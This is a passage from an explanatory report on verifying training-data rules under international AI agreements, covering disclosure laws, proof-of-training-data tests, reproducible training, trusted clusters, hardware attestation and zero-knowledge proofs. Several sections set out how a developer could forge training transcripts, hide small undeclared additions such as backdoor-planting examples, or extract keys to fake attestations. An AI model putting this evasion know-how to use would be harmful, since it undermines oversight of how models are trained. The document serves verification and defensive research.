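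A newer national standard, GB/T 45652-2025, deals specifically with the security of pre-training and fine-tuning data and took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" means it is recommended, but companies that need official approval have good reason to follow it.

This procedure specifies a unit, a random sample, a minimum sample size and a pass mark, all of which a data agreement would need. Up to 160 of the 4,000 items can fail, which is reasonable for a limit on the share of some kind of text. But the procedure would be a poor way to enforce a ban on a small dangerous dataset, because a random sample of 4,000 items from a corpus of billions would almost certainly contain none of it. The software test covers far more text, but it can find only what its filters can detect.

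Chinese reviewers also have an easier task than identifying synthetic data. They can usually decide whether a passage incites subversion by reading it, even if the legal category is vague. Readers often can't tell whether a model wrote a passage, and neither the passage nor the pass mark shows which model did.

### Can anyone check a description?

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu et al., 2026) argues that laws like the European and Californian ones have three gaps. The laws often don't require the disclosures needed to meet their goals. Regulators have few ways to ensure that disclosures are accurate. Even accurate disclosures may not change what developers do or what the public understands.

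The second gap matters most for verification. If a developer says that its corpus contains no material of a certain kind, an outsider with access only to the finished model could try to make it reproduce such material. But models can learn from a text without repeating it, and even determined attempts extract only part of what a model has memorised. If the model does repeat a passage, the same passage may have appeared in several sources, so the developer could have obtained it from one that it declared. Other facts, such as whether people consented to the use of their data, leave no trace in a model. Shen and colleagues therefore consider descriptions very hard to verify without the dataset itself, and think that any check may have to start with complaints from consumers, data workers or data vendors.

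An outsider might be able to ask whether a particular document is in the training corpus, see part of the corpus, or see all of it. More access helps, but even someone who sees the whole corpus still has to confirm that the developer trained on it and left nothing out. One way to test whether the developer trained on it is to check whether the model predicts the disclosed text better than similar text it never saw. Omissions are harder to find because a tester has to know what undisclosed data to look for.

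Debates about these laws often draw a comparison with food labels, which shows why this is a problem. A food regulator can buy a tin of soup and measure its salt, but someone who downloads a model has no comparable way to measure the synthetic share of its training data. Shen and colleagues see two options: require developers to reveal more, or develop techniques that verify claims while revealing less.

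Disclosure still has some value before either happens. It forces developers to keep records, because they can't describe a corpus they have lost track of. It also commits them to specific statements that others can compare with outside evidence. For example, OpenAI says the crawled data for GPT-6 Astra was collected from roughly March 2013 to May 2026, but the company was founded in December 2015. There may be an innocent explanation, such as older pages that someone else had collected, but a regulator can now ask about it. Likewise, if a developer names the model that generated its synthetic data, a regulator could check the claim against the records of that model's owner. A false answer can itself be an offence, which may be easier to prove than the violation it was meant to hide. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, who are probably its best chance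 of detecting a false statement that looks plausible.

### From domestic law to an agreement between rivals

An agreement could borrow a good deal from these laws. The EU form separates marketed generators of synthetic data from private ones and covers both pre-training and post-training. It would be a reasonable first draft of a declaration if it also required exact token counts and model versions. China's standard shows that a regulator can write sampling rules for a corpus and make companies apply them before they launch a service.

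The means of enforcement would be much harder to copy. The AI Office has power over foreign companies because they want to sell in Europe. A state that trains a model for its own use has no such reason to cooperate, and the EU duty begins only when a developer puts a model on the market. The AI Act and AB 2013 also exempt military and national security systems, which rivals would worry about most. The AI Act's exemption covers models used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and AB 2013's covers systems that developers build for such purposes and offer only to the federal government.

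The European and Californian laws also depend on people with a personal stake in the data. The EU summary is meant to help copyright holders, people whose personal data a developer used, and other affected groups defend their rights. A novelist has a reason to look for her books in a corpus and can sue if she finds them. But hardly anyone outside government has a similar reason to check whether a developer exceeded a cap on rephrased web pages. Distillation is a partial exception, because a company will want to know if someone has copied its model.

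The European Commission also kept the form vague partly to protect trade secrets, since competitors can read the published summaries. Inspectors under an agreement could receive fuller information in confidence, but they would work for a rival state, which might value those secrets more than any competitor would.

Chinese companies test their own training data, which may be acceptable when their own government can punish them for cheating. A rival government would want its own inspectors to draw the sample and judge it. Even then, the inspectors would be sampling the corpus they were given, and TC260-003 has no test that would show whether the finished model was trained on that corpus.

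## How can inspectors confirm that the declared data trained the model?

Even a perfect test of the declared corpus tells inspectors nothing about the model if the prover trained it on different data. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) address this problem in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They define proof-of-training-data as any procedure that lets a prover convince a verifier which data produced a given model, and they propose a set of tests as a first attempt at one.

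A useful procedure has to use much less computing power than training and allow for small differences in the final weights. Repeating the entire training run and comparing the results would be simplest, but a government that did this routinely would need as much computing power for its checks as all its AI developers use for training. Two runs on the same data also end with slightly different weights, because chips vary in how they carry out the arithmetic, so even an honest prover would fail an exact comparison.

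Many plans for AI agreements assume that inspectors will have a procedure for confirming that the declared data trained the model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for such agreements. Five of them include cryptographic proof of training, reruns of declared workloads, or both.

### From ownership disputes to hidden data

The idea comes from *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), which proposed a way for the owner of a stolen model to prove that they had trained it. The owner saves checkpoints during training and records which data went into each step. In a dispute, a judge picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them and checks whether the results match. A thief would have the final weights but not this history. Jia and colleagues argued that constructing a believable history from the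 final weights would take at least as much computation as training, so forgery would not be worthwhile.

The scheme was designed only to prevent forgeries that cost less than honest training. That limit makes sense if the forger is a thief trying to avoid the expense of training, but a state might be willing to spend twice the cost of a run to hide what data went into it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) also cites later work that produced false proofs cheaply, and it lists a version of the scheme that can withstand them as an unsolved problem.

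Proof-of-training-data sets a higher standard, because the prover must be unable to get a false record accepted with any feasible amount of computation. Choi and colleagues split this into two conditions. A record is faithful if the declared data and code lead from each checkpoint to the next. It is unique if the prover could not have found another dataset that would honestly lead to the same final weights. Faithfulness alone is not enough, because a record that starts from weights already trained on hidden data could be faithful at every step and still conceal that data.

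They also assume that a prover will lie only if it expects not to be caught. The verifier therefore needs only a high chance of catching a lie, which takes far fewer resources than certainty.

### A random seed made from the data

The prover first hands over a training transcript, which contains the training data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. Developers of large models routinely save checkpoints. Handing the transcript to a rival raises secrecy problems, which Choi and colleagues leave to later work.

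Training has two random ingredients, the starting weights and the order of the data. A computer generates both from a seed, a number that fixes everything a random-number generator will produce. Developers normally choose the seed themselves. Under the protocol, the prover has to calculate it from the dataset using a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any file into a short code and gives an unrelated code if the file changes at all. The prover hashes each item, joins the results together, adds a small number and hashes the whole string again:

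s = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r )

Here s is the seed, H is the hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the items in the dataset, and ∘ joins one string to the next. The prover chooses r, so an honest developer can train on the same data several times with different seeds. Publicly known generators then turn s into the starting weights and the data order.

If the prover later changes even one character of the data, the seed changes, and so do the starting weights and the entire order of the training data. A prover that trained on one dataset therefore can't swap in another and keep its checkpoints, because they wouldn't match the order that the new dataset requires. The inspector can recompute the seed by hashing the data, which takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training.

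The seed also determines which items are held out of training. These items form the validation set, which inspectors use as a baseline for how well the model predicts unfamiliar text. This prevents the prover from picking items that would skew the comparison in its favor.

Developers who add data partway through a run can calculate a new seed for each new batch, as long as each batch is large enough that nobody could try all its possible orders. The argument for uniqueness is informal, though, and relies on the observation that large neural networks end up with very different weights when they start from different ones. Simple linear models end up with nearly the same weights wherever they start, so the seed wouldn't protect them.

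### What a checkpoint has memorised

The inspector now has to test whether the checkpoints match the declared order. Choi and colleagues found that a language model briefly becomes better at predicting the text it has just trained on, and then gradually forgets it. They measure this with the model's loss, a number that is higher when its predictions are worse. For an item d and a checkpoint with weights W, the memorisation score is:

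M(d, W) = (mean loss of W on the validation set) − (loss of W on d)

Suppose a checkpoint has a mean loss of 3.20 on the validation set and a loss of 3.08 on a particular web page. Its memorisation score for that page is the difference, 0.12. If the score was 0.01 at the previous checkpoint, it has risen by 0.11, which suggests that the model trained on the page between the two checkpoints. Subtracting the previous score corrects for pages that are easy to predict, which have a high score whether or not the model trained on them.

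One page is weak evidence, so the inspector samples many. The test compares the pages declared for the latest segment (the stretch of training between two checkpoints) with pages drawn from the whole corpus. If the declared order is false, a page from the latest segment has a 50% chance of showing a larger jump than the corpus median. The probability that at least 65 out of 100 such pages would exceed the median by luck is about 0.2%. The inspector can pool the results from all the checkpoints, so each checkpoint needs only a few samples.

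Inspectors can use the same scores to check whether the prover left out some of the data it declared, which it might do to claim credit for safety training that never happened. By definition, a tenth of the validation pages have jumps below the validation set's 10th percentile. About a tenth of the skipped pages should too, because the model trained on neither. So if the prover skipped half of a segment, at least 5% of the segment's declared pages should fall below that threshold. If only 1% do, the prover can have skipped no more than about 10% of the segment.

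None of this requires any training. The inspector only runs the model on a small sample of text.

### Weight changes and retraining

The inspector treats the model's weights as the coordinates of a point and measures how far that point moved between each checkpoint and the next. These distances usually change smoothly over a run, so a sudden long move suggests that something undeclared happened between those two checkpoints. The loss on the validation set should also change smoothly.

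Any suspicious segment goes on a list for retraining, together with a few that the inspector picks at random. The inspector loads the checkpoint from the start of the segment, trains on the declared data in the declared order, and compares the resulting weights with the checkpoint that the prover declared:

error = (distance between the retrained and declared weights) ÷ (average distance the two moved from the starting checkpoint)

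With an error of 0.1, for example, the two versions differ by a tenth of the distance they travelled. The inspector can measure how much error comes from chip noise by retraining the same segment several times. The tolerance needs to be far enough above that noise to avoid false accusations, but low enough that a cheating prover can't exploit it.

Retraining a segment of the run gives the most direct evidence, but it takes as much compute as training it did originally. Retraining 5% of the segments therefore adds 5% to the compute used for the run.

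### Which false transcripts did the tests catch?

Choi and colleagues tried the protocol on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters (weights). They trained it on about 8.8 billion tokens of OpenWebText and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which gave 18 segments of about 490 million tokens each. They also examined published checkpoints from Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes from 70 million to 1 billion parameters. Pythia was convenient because its developer, EleutherAI, published the exact order of the training data.

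The memorisation jump appeared at the right checkpoint in GPT-2 and was usually visible in a sample of 1% of the data. At that sampling rate, the checks take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any retraining. The inspector needs four sets of losses, each on a sample equal to 1% of the data, and calculating a loss takes about a third as much computation as training on the same item.

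The effect was clearer in the larger Pythia models, which is encouraging for an agreement that covers very large models. It faded towards the end of training, when weight updates are smaller. By the last few checkpoints it was hard to see in the 70-million-parameter model but still clear in the 1-billion-parameter model.

The researchers then simulated several kinds of false transcript.

| False transcript | What gave it away |
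|---|---|
| Two separate runs joined together and declared as one | A long move in the weights at the join, after which the model had no memory of the earlier data |
| Invented checkpoints placed between real ones | The invented checkpoints had not memorised the data declared for them, although their validation loss looked normal |
| 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's declared data left out | Too many of the declared items showed little or no jump in memorisation |
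| Undeclared data added to one segment | A longer move in the weights, and a mismatch after retraining; the memorisation test found nothing |

The test for skipped data worked poorly on the smallest Pythia model but well on GPT-2 and the two larger Pythias. Choi and colleagues recommend using it to decide which segments to retrain, because it sets only an upper limit on the amount skipped. They don't claim to have listed every possible deception. They warn that a combination of deceptions might defeat tests that catch each one separately, and that misreported training settings or very small changes to the weights might also go undetected.

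### The problem of undeclared additions

The last row of the table is the most important for most data rules. A prover that wants to exceed a share cap or use a restricted domain will train on forbidden data alongside the declared data. The memorisation test covers only the declared items, which look normal because the model did train on them.

In the GPT-2 experiment, the researchers picked one segment and added either 50% more web text or 5% more data consisting of computer code. Sampling 1% of the declared data revealed no difference. But both additions made the weights move further than in neighbouring segments, and both produced a clear mismatch when the researchers retrained the segment.

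If the prover added data to every segment, the addition would be harder to spot from the weight changes because no segment would stand out. The inspector therefore also retrains some segments chosen at random. The chance of catching a violation this way depends on how many segments contain extra data. If a run has 100 segments and the prover added data to 30 of them, an inspector who retrains 5 has a (70/100) × (69/99) × (68/98) × (67/97) × (66/96), or about 16%, chance of missing all 30. The inspector would therefore catch the violation about 84% of the time, and retraining 9 segments would raise that to about 97%. But if the prover added data to only one segment, retraining 5 would catch it just 5% of the time, and the inspector would need to retrain 95 segments for a 95% chance of catching it.

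These figures depend on retraining always exposing a tampered segment, which it does only if the addition is fairly large. The smallest addition Choi and colleagues tested was about 3% of a segment. The thousand reasoning examples that greatly improved Qwen2.5's mathematics came to 4.7 million tokens, about 1% of a segment in the GPT-2 experiment. If a developer divided a corpus of 18 trillion tokens into 100 segments, those examples would make up about one token in 38,000 of a single segment. Their effect on the weights could easily be smaller than the chip noise, so an inspector might retrain the right segment and still find nothing wrong. Choi and colleagues accept that their protocol can't yet detect small additions, such as a few copyrighted works or the examples needed to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off).

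### Why 90% is easier than 100%

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) account for this weakness in the scope of *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the think tank RAND. The paper covers only activities that use thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. They therefore think their methods could verify a rule about 90% of a leading model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about 100% of it, because a developer could break the second rule with little computation. They also point out that verification often relies on random samples and approximations, which make a small violation hard to distinguish from statistical noise.

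A cap on the share of synthetic data can still work despite this limitation. Suppose inspectors can rule out hidden additions larger than 5% of the declared corpus, and the declared corpus is 10% synthetic. If the prover secretly adds as much synthetic text as it can, the true share is 15 parts in 105, or about 14%. Negotiators who wanted to keep the true share at or below 10% could set the declared cap at 5.5%, though honest developers would then lose some useful data.

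A ban on a restricted domain has no such margin. Even if inspectors could rule out hidden additions larger than 0.01% of an 18-trillion-token corpus, which is far better than these experiments achieved, the prover could still hide 1.8 billion tokens. That is probably more than enough to teach a model a dangerous subject. A rule on approved generators has the same problem if it is meant to stop distillation from small sets of examples.

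### Leaving less room for forgery

Baker and colleagues propose combining retraining with many more constraints on what a believable transcript can look like, some of which concern the prover's resources. If inspectors can account for nearly all the work that a prover's chips have done, the prover has little spare computing power to construct a false record. That would bring the problem back towards the easier one that Jia and colleagues tried to solve, where a forgery fails if it needs more computation than the forger can do. This depends on inspectors knowing about all the prover's chips.

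For a more detailed record, inspectors could require a retrained segment to reproduce the model's intermediate values as well as its final weights, or to match values that secure hardware logged during the original run. They could also supply a number partway through training that affects everything afterwards. The prover couldn't produce results that depend on the number until the inspectors revealed it, so it would have less opportunity to prepare or alter them.

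Inspectors need to check the training code separately, because a prover might submit a program that appears to train a model but does something else. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring the code to come in separate parts that match the mathematical steps of training. One part would calculate the loss, another would work out how the loss depends on each weight, and a third would apply a simple rule to update the weights. The inspector could replace the second part with a trusted version and see whether the results agree.

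Inspectors could also look for departures from known patterns. Performance usually improves along a predictable curve as training continues, so inspectors could look more closely at checkpoints that stray from it. But these patterns are imprecise and may not apply to unusual models, so an honest developer with a new technique might look suspicious. More constraints make forgery harder, because a false record has to satisfy all of them at once, but Baker and colleagues say it is unclear which constraints would be enough to rule out forgeries, and that researchers have run only limited tests.

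### Recording every update

Two projects from September 2026 address undeclared additions more directly. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) describe a system meant to let machine-learning researchers prove how they trained the models in their papers. A program runs alongside training and logs every update to the weights, whereas Choi and colleagues had a checkpoint only every thousand steps.

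Each entry contains a hash of the data and fingerprints of the weights before and after the update. The fingerprint after one update must match the one before the next, so a prover can't insert an extra update between them without causing a mismatch. After recording an update, the program may select it for replay, repeating the calculation to check whether the declared data gives the declared result. It replays about 1% of updates.

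To make a fingerprint quickly, the program combines the weights in a fixed set of ways and hashes the results. The fingerprint doesn't capture everything about the weights, but Liu and Sharma prove that any change that leaves it intact must alter many weights, which makes the change easier for a replay to detect. They also tried to defeat the fingerprint by searching for altered weights that would match it. In a 100-million-parameter model, the system detected every alteration that meaningfully changed the model's output.

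They tested models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest model, the system made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory. It almost always detected additions, omissions and substitutions that were large enough, by the standards of earlier studies, to corrupt a model effectively. In the same tests, the statistical method of Choi and colleagues could not reliably detect additions.

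In these tests, Liu and Sharma spread the tampering evenly over the run. If a prover declares false data for only one update, replaying 1% of updates has about a 1% chance of selecting it. With 300 false updates, the chance of selecting at least one is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. Like segment retraining, the system is therefore likely to miss a short, concentrated violation, although it divides the run much more finely.

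It also relies on a program that runs on the prover's own computers. Liu and Sharma protect this program by scrambling its code, and they assume that the prover can't forge its behaviour, extract its secrets or modify it unnoticed. That is reasonable for a public leaderboard of research models. But a state would physically control the machines and have help from its intelligence agencies, so a rival would have little reason to accept the assumption. A stronger version would replace the scrambled program with a cryptographic proof, but this would take much more computation.

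### Training that anyone can repeat exactly

Chip noise is the other main obstacle, because a prover can disguise small changes as noise. The noise comes largely from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only four digits and has to add 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 1,000 and 0.4 first, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding the second 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. Chips split long sums into pieces and add them in different orders, so the same training step can give slightly different weights on different hardware.

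In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed this variation. Their company, Gensyn, wrote a library of mathematical operations that always adds numbers in the same order and rounds them in the same way. They also fixed the order of the data so that it doesn't depend on how many chips a developer uses. They trained a model with 1.61 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100 chips for about four weeks. Anyone can replay any of its 80,957 steps on a single machine, even one with a different kind of chip, and should get the same weights down to the last bit.

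With such a record, an inspector can require a replayed step to match the original result exactly, so even one undeclared page in that step would cause an unmistakable mismatch. Donaghy and colleagues argue that earlier methods can't rule out undisclosed data, but that theirs can if people check every step. Since no single machine could do that in a reasonable time, they suggest that many volunteers each check a few steps.

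A state inspector who checked only a sample would still face the odds described above. For most of the run, each step covered 4.7 million tokens, almost exactly the size of the thousand-example reasoning dataset. A prover could fit an undeclared dataset of that size into one step, and an inspector who replayed 5% of the steps would have a 5% chance of finding it. To be certain, the inspector would have to repeat the whole run. That could be worthwhile for a few models that a rival considered especially dangerous, but not routinely.

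Exact repetition also slows the prover's training. On the 48 chips, Gensyn's software processed text about five times more slowly than well-optimised standard software, and nearly seven times more slowly when it also hashed the weights after every step, as it did for the released model. This wouldn't count against a limit on total operations, because the chips do the same work more slowly, but a developer would need several times as many chips to finish on schedule. Donaghy and colleagues expect to greatly reduce the slowdown from hashing. Even so, few companies would accept a slowdown this large unless their rivals had to accept it too, which an agreement could require.

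The library is proprietary, so a state would want its own experts to inspect the code or write an equivalent before relying on it.

### How close is this to use?

All of these experiments are small by the standards of an agreement. Gensyn's run took about 4 × 10^21 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is below the level at which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would start monitoring, and about 1/250 of the largest run the draft would allow. The GPT-2 experiment was about 1/150,000 of that limit.

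The memorisation signal gets stronger in larger models, so scale may not be the hardest part. Reinforcement learning is a more basic difficulty, because the model generates data as it learns, while the protocol of Choi and colleagues requires the data to be hashed before training starts. Baker and colleagues think that inspectors might be able to check how the data was generated instead. Choi and colleagues' protocol also excludes methods that train several models together, and they tested it only on language models. It may need adjusting for image models, which are often trained on the same data many times.

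Inspectors may also lack the hardware to retrain a segment. They need chips that can run the prover's code, and a leading developer may use a vast cluster of specialised chips that no inspectorate could afford. Choi and colleagues suggest a way around this, which they have not tested. The inspector would ask the prover to retrain the segment on the prover's cluster and save checkpoints much closer together. The inspector would then pick one of the shorter segments and repeat the request until the segment was small enough to check independently.

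The two newer systems came out three months after Scher called for more research on such methods. They improve the odds of catching undeclared data, but they don't overturn his conclusion. Neither has faced a determined attack by outsiders, let alone by a state, and nobody has demonstrated either on a model near the frontier.

An agreement would also have to require some preparation before training began. Inspectors can't add a seed made from the data to a finished run, and they can't recover checkpoints or logs that a developer never saved. A verifier may have no transcript that meets these standards for models that already exist when an agreement takes effect, and developers could keep building new models from them. Requiring developers to calculate seeds from their data and save regular checkpoints would be a small burden now, even if the tests that use those records take years to mature.

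## Can inspectors check training data without seeing its secrets?

A training transcript contains much of what a rival would want to steal. The corpus may include medical records, licensed books or classified documents, and its composition shows how the developer selects, rewrites and mixes data. A prover could hand over only the hashes of its data, which would keep the data secret and stop the prover from changing it later. But an inspector can't tell from a hash whether a page is about gardening or nerve agents, or whether a person or a model wrote it, so a person or a program still has to read the data to judge its content.

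### Supervised reading

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues gives inspectors supervised access to training data, and its technical body can refuse a training run if that access is inadequate. Article IV lets the body's staff read the data at the training site or through a secure system the body has approved. The state being inspected must log their access and protect the data against copying, and inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of the facility. The commentary's list of data to protect includes personal and health information, classified material, trade secrets and confidential banking data.

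Baker and colleagues note that host-state representatives have escorted nuclear inspectors for decades. But these rules protect files better than ideas. An inspector can't memorise a corpus, but can easily remember that 40% of it was rephrased web text, or what instructions the developer gave its generator. The technical body would also share information about declared runs with the American and Chinese governments, so developers would reasonably worry about where their methods might end up.

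Human inspectors also can't read enough of the data. One inspector reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need nearly 300,000 years to read the 17 trillion tokens that Arcee AI used to train Trinity. Software has to do most of the reading, so the two sides need a computer they both trust to run it.

### A cluster that both sides guard

Baker and colleagues propose trusted clusters, small groups of chips that the two sides secure together. The verifier supplies and operates the chips, so it can trust the results. The prover controls the room around them, where it blocks outside connections (including radio signals), supervises the operators and checks what they carry out. An inspection could work like this:

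1. Before training, the prover gives the verifier a hash of the corpus.
2. The two sides agree on the tests and on what the answer may contain.
3. The prover brings the corpus into the cluster, which recalculates the hash to confirm that the data is the same.
4. The cluster runs the tests, and the prover checks that only the agreed answer leaves the room.

The answer might be a single "pass" or "fail", which reveals very little, but several answers together can reveal much more. If the verifier could ask whether more than 50% of the data is synthetic, then whether more than 25% or 75% is, depending on the answer, and so on, ten questions would reveal the share to within about a tenth of a percentage point. An agreement would need to limit the questions in advance.

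A cluster that only classifies text could be small. By the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token, a classifier with 100 million parameters would need 3.4 × 10^21 operations to process 17 trillion tokens. Sixteen H100s could do that in two or three days if they ran as efficiently as they do in training. Retraining segments of the run would take a larger cluster.

The verdict applies only to the corpus that the prover brings in. The hash shows that this is the corpus the prover declared, but inspectors still need the memorisation and retraining tests to check whether the model was trained on it.

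The cluster may be hard to build, even though the idea is simple. Baker and colleagues list building it among the remaining tasks. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and argue that work on it must start early.

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. Radiation from a warhead component can show that it contains plutonium, but a detailed measurement could also reveal secrets of its design. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed equipment to address this in a project called the Trilateral Initiative. The equipment measured radiation from an object in a closed container. An "information barrier" hid the readings and showed inspectors only whether the object met agreed conditions, such as containing more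 than a set mass of plutonium. The host had to trust that the equipment would not reveal secrets, and the inspectors had to trust that nobody had rigged it to show a pass.

The three parties never put the system into routine use, so it is more useful as a design precedent than as evidence that the design works. They also had an easier measurement to make, because instruments can estimate the mass of plutonium from its radiation, but no instrument can determine whether a model wrote a paragraph.

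### Hardware that vouches for its own work

Some chips can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip can then issue an attestation, a signed statement about what it ran. In the procedure that *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes, the chip calculates a hash of the program, runs it, and signs a document containing that hash and a hash of the program's input and output. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, then hashes its own copy of the program and compares the result with the program hash in the document.

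The two sides could inspect a corpus by agreeing on a program that reads the secret data, applies a classifier, and outputs the verdict along with the corpus's hash. The verifier would learn that this exact program gave this verdict on the declared corpus, without seeing the corpus. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) points out that the guarantee depends on the software, because a program inside the protected area could still copy the data out. Both sides therefore need to be able to examine all the software, including the operating system, and remove features such as remote login.

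The same hardware could also be used to verify training. Baker and colleagues suggest that chips could sign certificates stating which code and data produced a model. If the chips could run only approved system software, that software could also stop the prover from leaving out certificates for runs it wanted to hide. This would detect undeclared additions better than sampling does. But a certificate identifies data only by its hash, and a prover might disguise the data, so inspectors would still have to examine the content separately.

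This method is partly in use. NVIDIA's H100 has a protected mode, and Baker and colleagues describe a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute used such technology for confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Using it to check a state's compliance is much harder. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), attestation on AI chips still needs research and development before governments could rely on it.

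The main weakness is that the prover owns the machines. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract signing keys from current Intel and AMD secure processors, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The owner could then sign a false attestation that looked genuine. The attack also undermined attestation on NVIDIA's AI chips. A verifier therefore has to assume that a state can do this too.

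An attacker can exploit other flaws without access to a finished server. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies. A rival may also have designed or manufactured the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable state tampering with a chip during design or production.

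The usual reply is that inspectors can guard the hardware. Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident cameras and random chip inspections, and Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspection can often replace technical methods that aren't ready. This is a good defense against attacks that require opening a server, provided inspectors have enough access to notice. It doesn't help against a flaw already present when the chip left the factory. Replacing chips would also be expensive. Baker and colleagues put the cost of 4 million H100s at $120 billion.

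Secure hardware looks more promising for a few inspection machines than for every training chip. Neither side can easily tamper with machines in a room that both sides guard, and the hardware adds a second layer of protection to a trusted cluster.

### Recording what the chips exchange

Inspectors could attach separate devices that record the data passing between the prover's chips, so that they don't have to trust the chips themselves. Baker and colleagues suggest logging a random sample of this traffic and checking whether it matches the declared training run. The logs would mostly contain intermediate results, so inspectors would need to repeat parts of the calculation to connect the logs to particular pages in the corpus.

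The strongest version would require developers to redesign the equipment around the chips, because some connections are built into the same package. Recorders further from the chips are easier to install but capture less, and they are useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the prover shares the key.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are a more ambitious proposal. A separate security processor would sit beside each AI chip, in an enclosure that could disable the chip if someone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart describe how the processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with what the declared work should have produced. Inspectors would see only the result of the comparison. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that one version could be ready in under two years and then added to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of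 no significant progress on a related class of security mechanisms built into the chips themselves, and still expected robust versions to take two to five years.

Rivals would also have to trust the device. In *Part III* of a series on FlexHEGs, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that the rivals could design it together, or include two security processors, one from each side, and lock the device if the processors' outputs differ. Inspectors would take finished devices apart to look for sabotage. If they examined one in every thousand devices and a factory had compromised 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one compromised device.

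Cankaya and colleagues put the recorder at the edge of the data centre, where fewer cables need watching:

1. A device hashes everything that enters or leaves and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
2. An optical splitter, which divides the light in a fibre, gives the prover a copy of that message, so it can confirm that nothing else is going out.
3. The prover stores the original data.
4. The verifier later picks some hashes, and the prover must supply the matching data to a separate secure cluster for analysis.

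If the prover misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. Neither side needs to trust a processor the other controls, because each can watch the outputs of the other's equipment. The design exists only on paper and in a small simulation, although Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

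Recording hashes of the traffic that crosses a data centre's boundary is meant mainly for models that serve customers, but it could also help inspectors check training data. A corpus collected from the web has to enter the data centre at some point, so the hashes would show when it arrived and commit the prover to its content. Synthetic data generated and used inside the same data centre would never cross the boundary, so inspectors would need recorders between the chips, or another method, to find it.

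### Proof without disclosure

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover show that a calculation is correct while keeping its inputs secret. The prover first makes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the data and weights without revealing them. The prover then expresses training as a huge set of equations and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them. The verifier has to trust the mathematics and the software but doesn't need a trusted chip.

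One common technique lets the verifier check a calculation without repeating it. Suppose the prover claims that a billion products add up to a certain total, as happens when a model multiplies large tables of numbers. In each round, the verifier sends a random number, and the prover's reply reduces the claim to one with half as many terms. After about 30 rounds, a single value remains, which the verifier checks against the commitment. A prover who lied about the total would be extremely unlikely to get random numbers that let the lie pass.

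The verifier can check a proof in seconds at most, but the prover takes a very long time to produce it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives several reasons. Many proof systems use 256-bit numbers, whereas AI chips get their speed from 8- or 16-bit numbers. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation.

Kaizen, a 2024 system, took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image classifier with 10 million parameters. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved a step for language models with up to 13 billion parameters, but it kept the original weights fixed and trained only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, on a single example.

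| System | What it proves | Largest model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (2024) | One step of full training | 10 million parameters | 15 minutes, plus 4 for the commitment |
| zkLoRA (2025) | One step of adapter training | 13 billion parameters | 4 minutes, plus up to 9 for the commitments |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | A finished model's score on text the auditor chooses | 13 billion parameters | 2 minutes for the main operations, plus about 30 for the commitment |

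The last system avoids the computation needed to prove training by testing only the trained model. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) make the developer commit to the weights before the auditor picks the test material, so the developer can't tune the model to the test. They calculated the total proving time by adding up separate measurements of the parts. The system could support Scher's suggested limit on benchmark scores without revealing the model, but it would show nothing about the training data.

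Xia and colleagues estimate that proving an adapter-training step takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, the four-week run that produced OPEN-1B would take about 77 years to prove on the same chips. Unlike adapter training, full training changes every weight, so the proof could well take longer.

Proofs are more realistic for small datasets. The fine-tuning on a thousand reasoning examples took 26 minutes, so a proof might take about 18 days at the same overhead. That is slow, but the proof would cover every step between the committed starting weights and the finished model, so even a few undeclared examples would make it fail. An inspector who retrains a sample of segments would probably miss them.

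### Who chooses the classifier?

A proof that a model was trained on certain data doesn't show whether that data is synthetic or forbidden. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) come closest to verifying a data rule in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, where they prove that training kept to quotas on labelled sources. A limit on the share of synthetic data could be checked the same way, but the proof would still be valid if the developer had labelled synthetic text as human.

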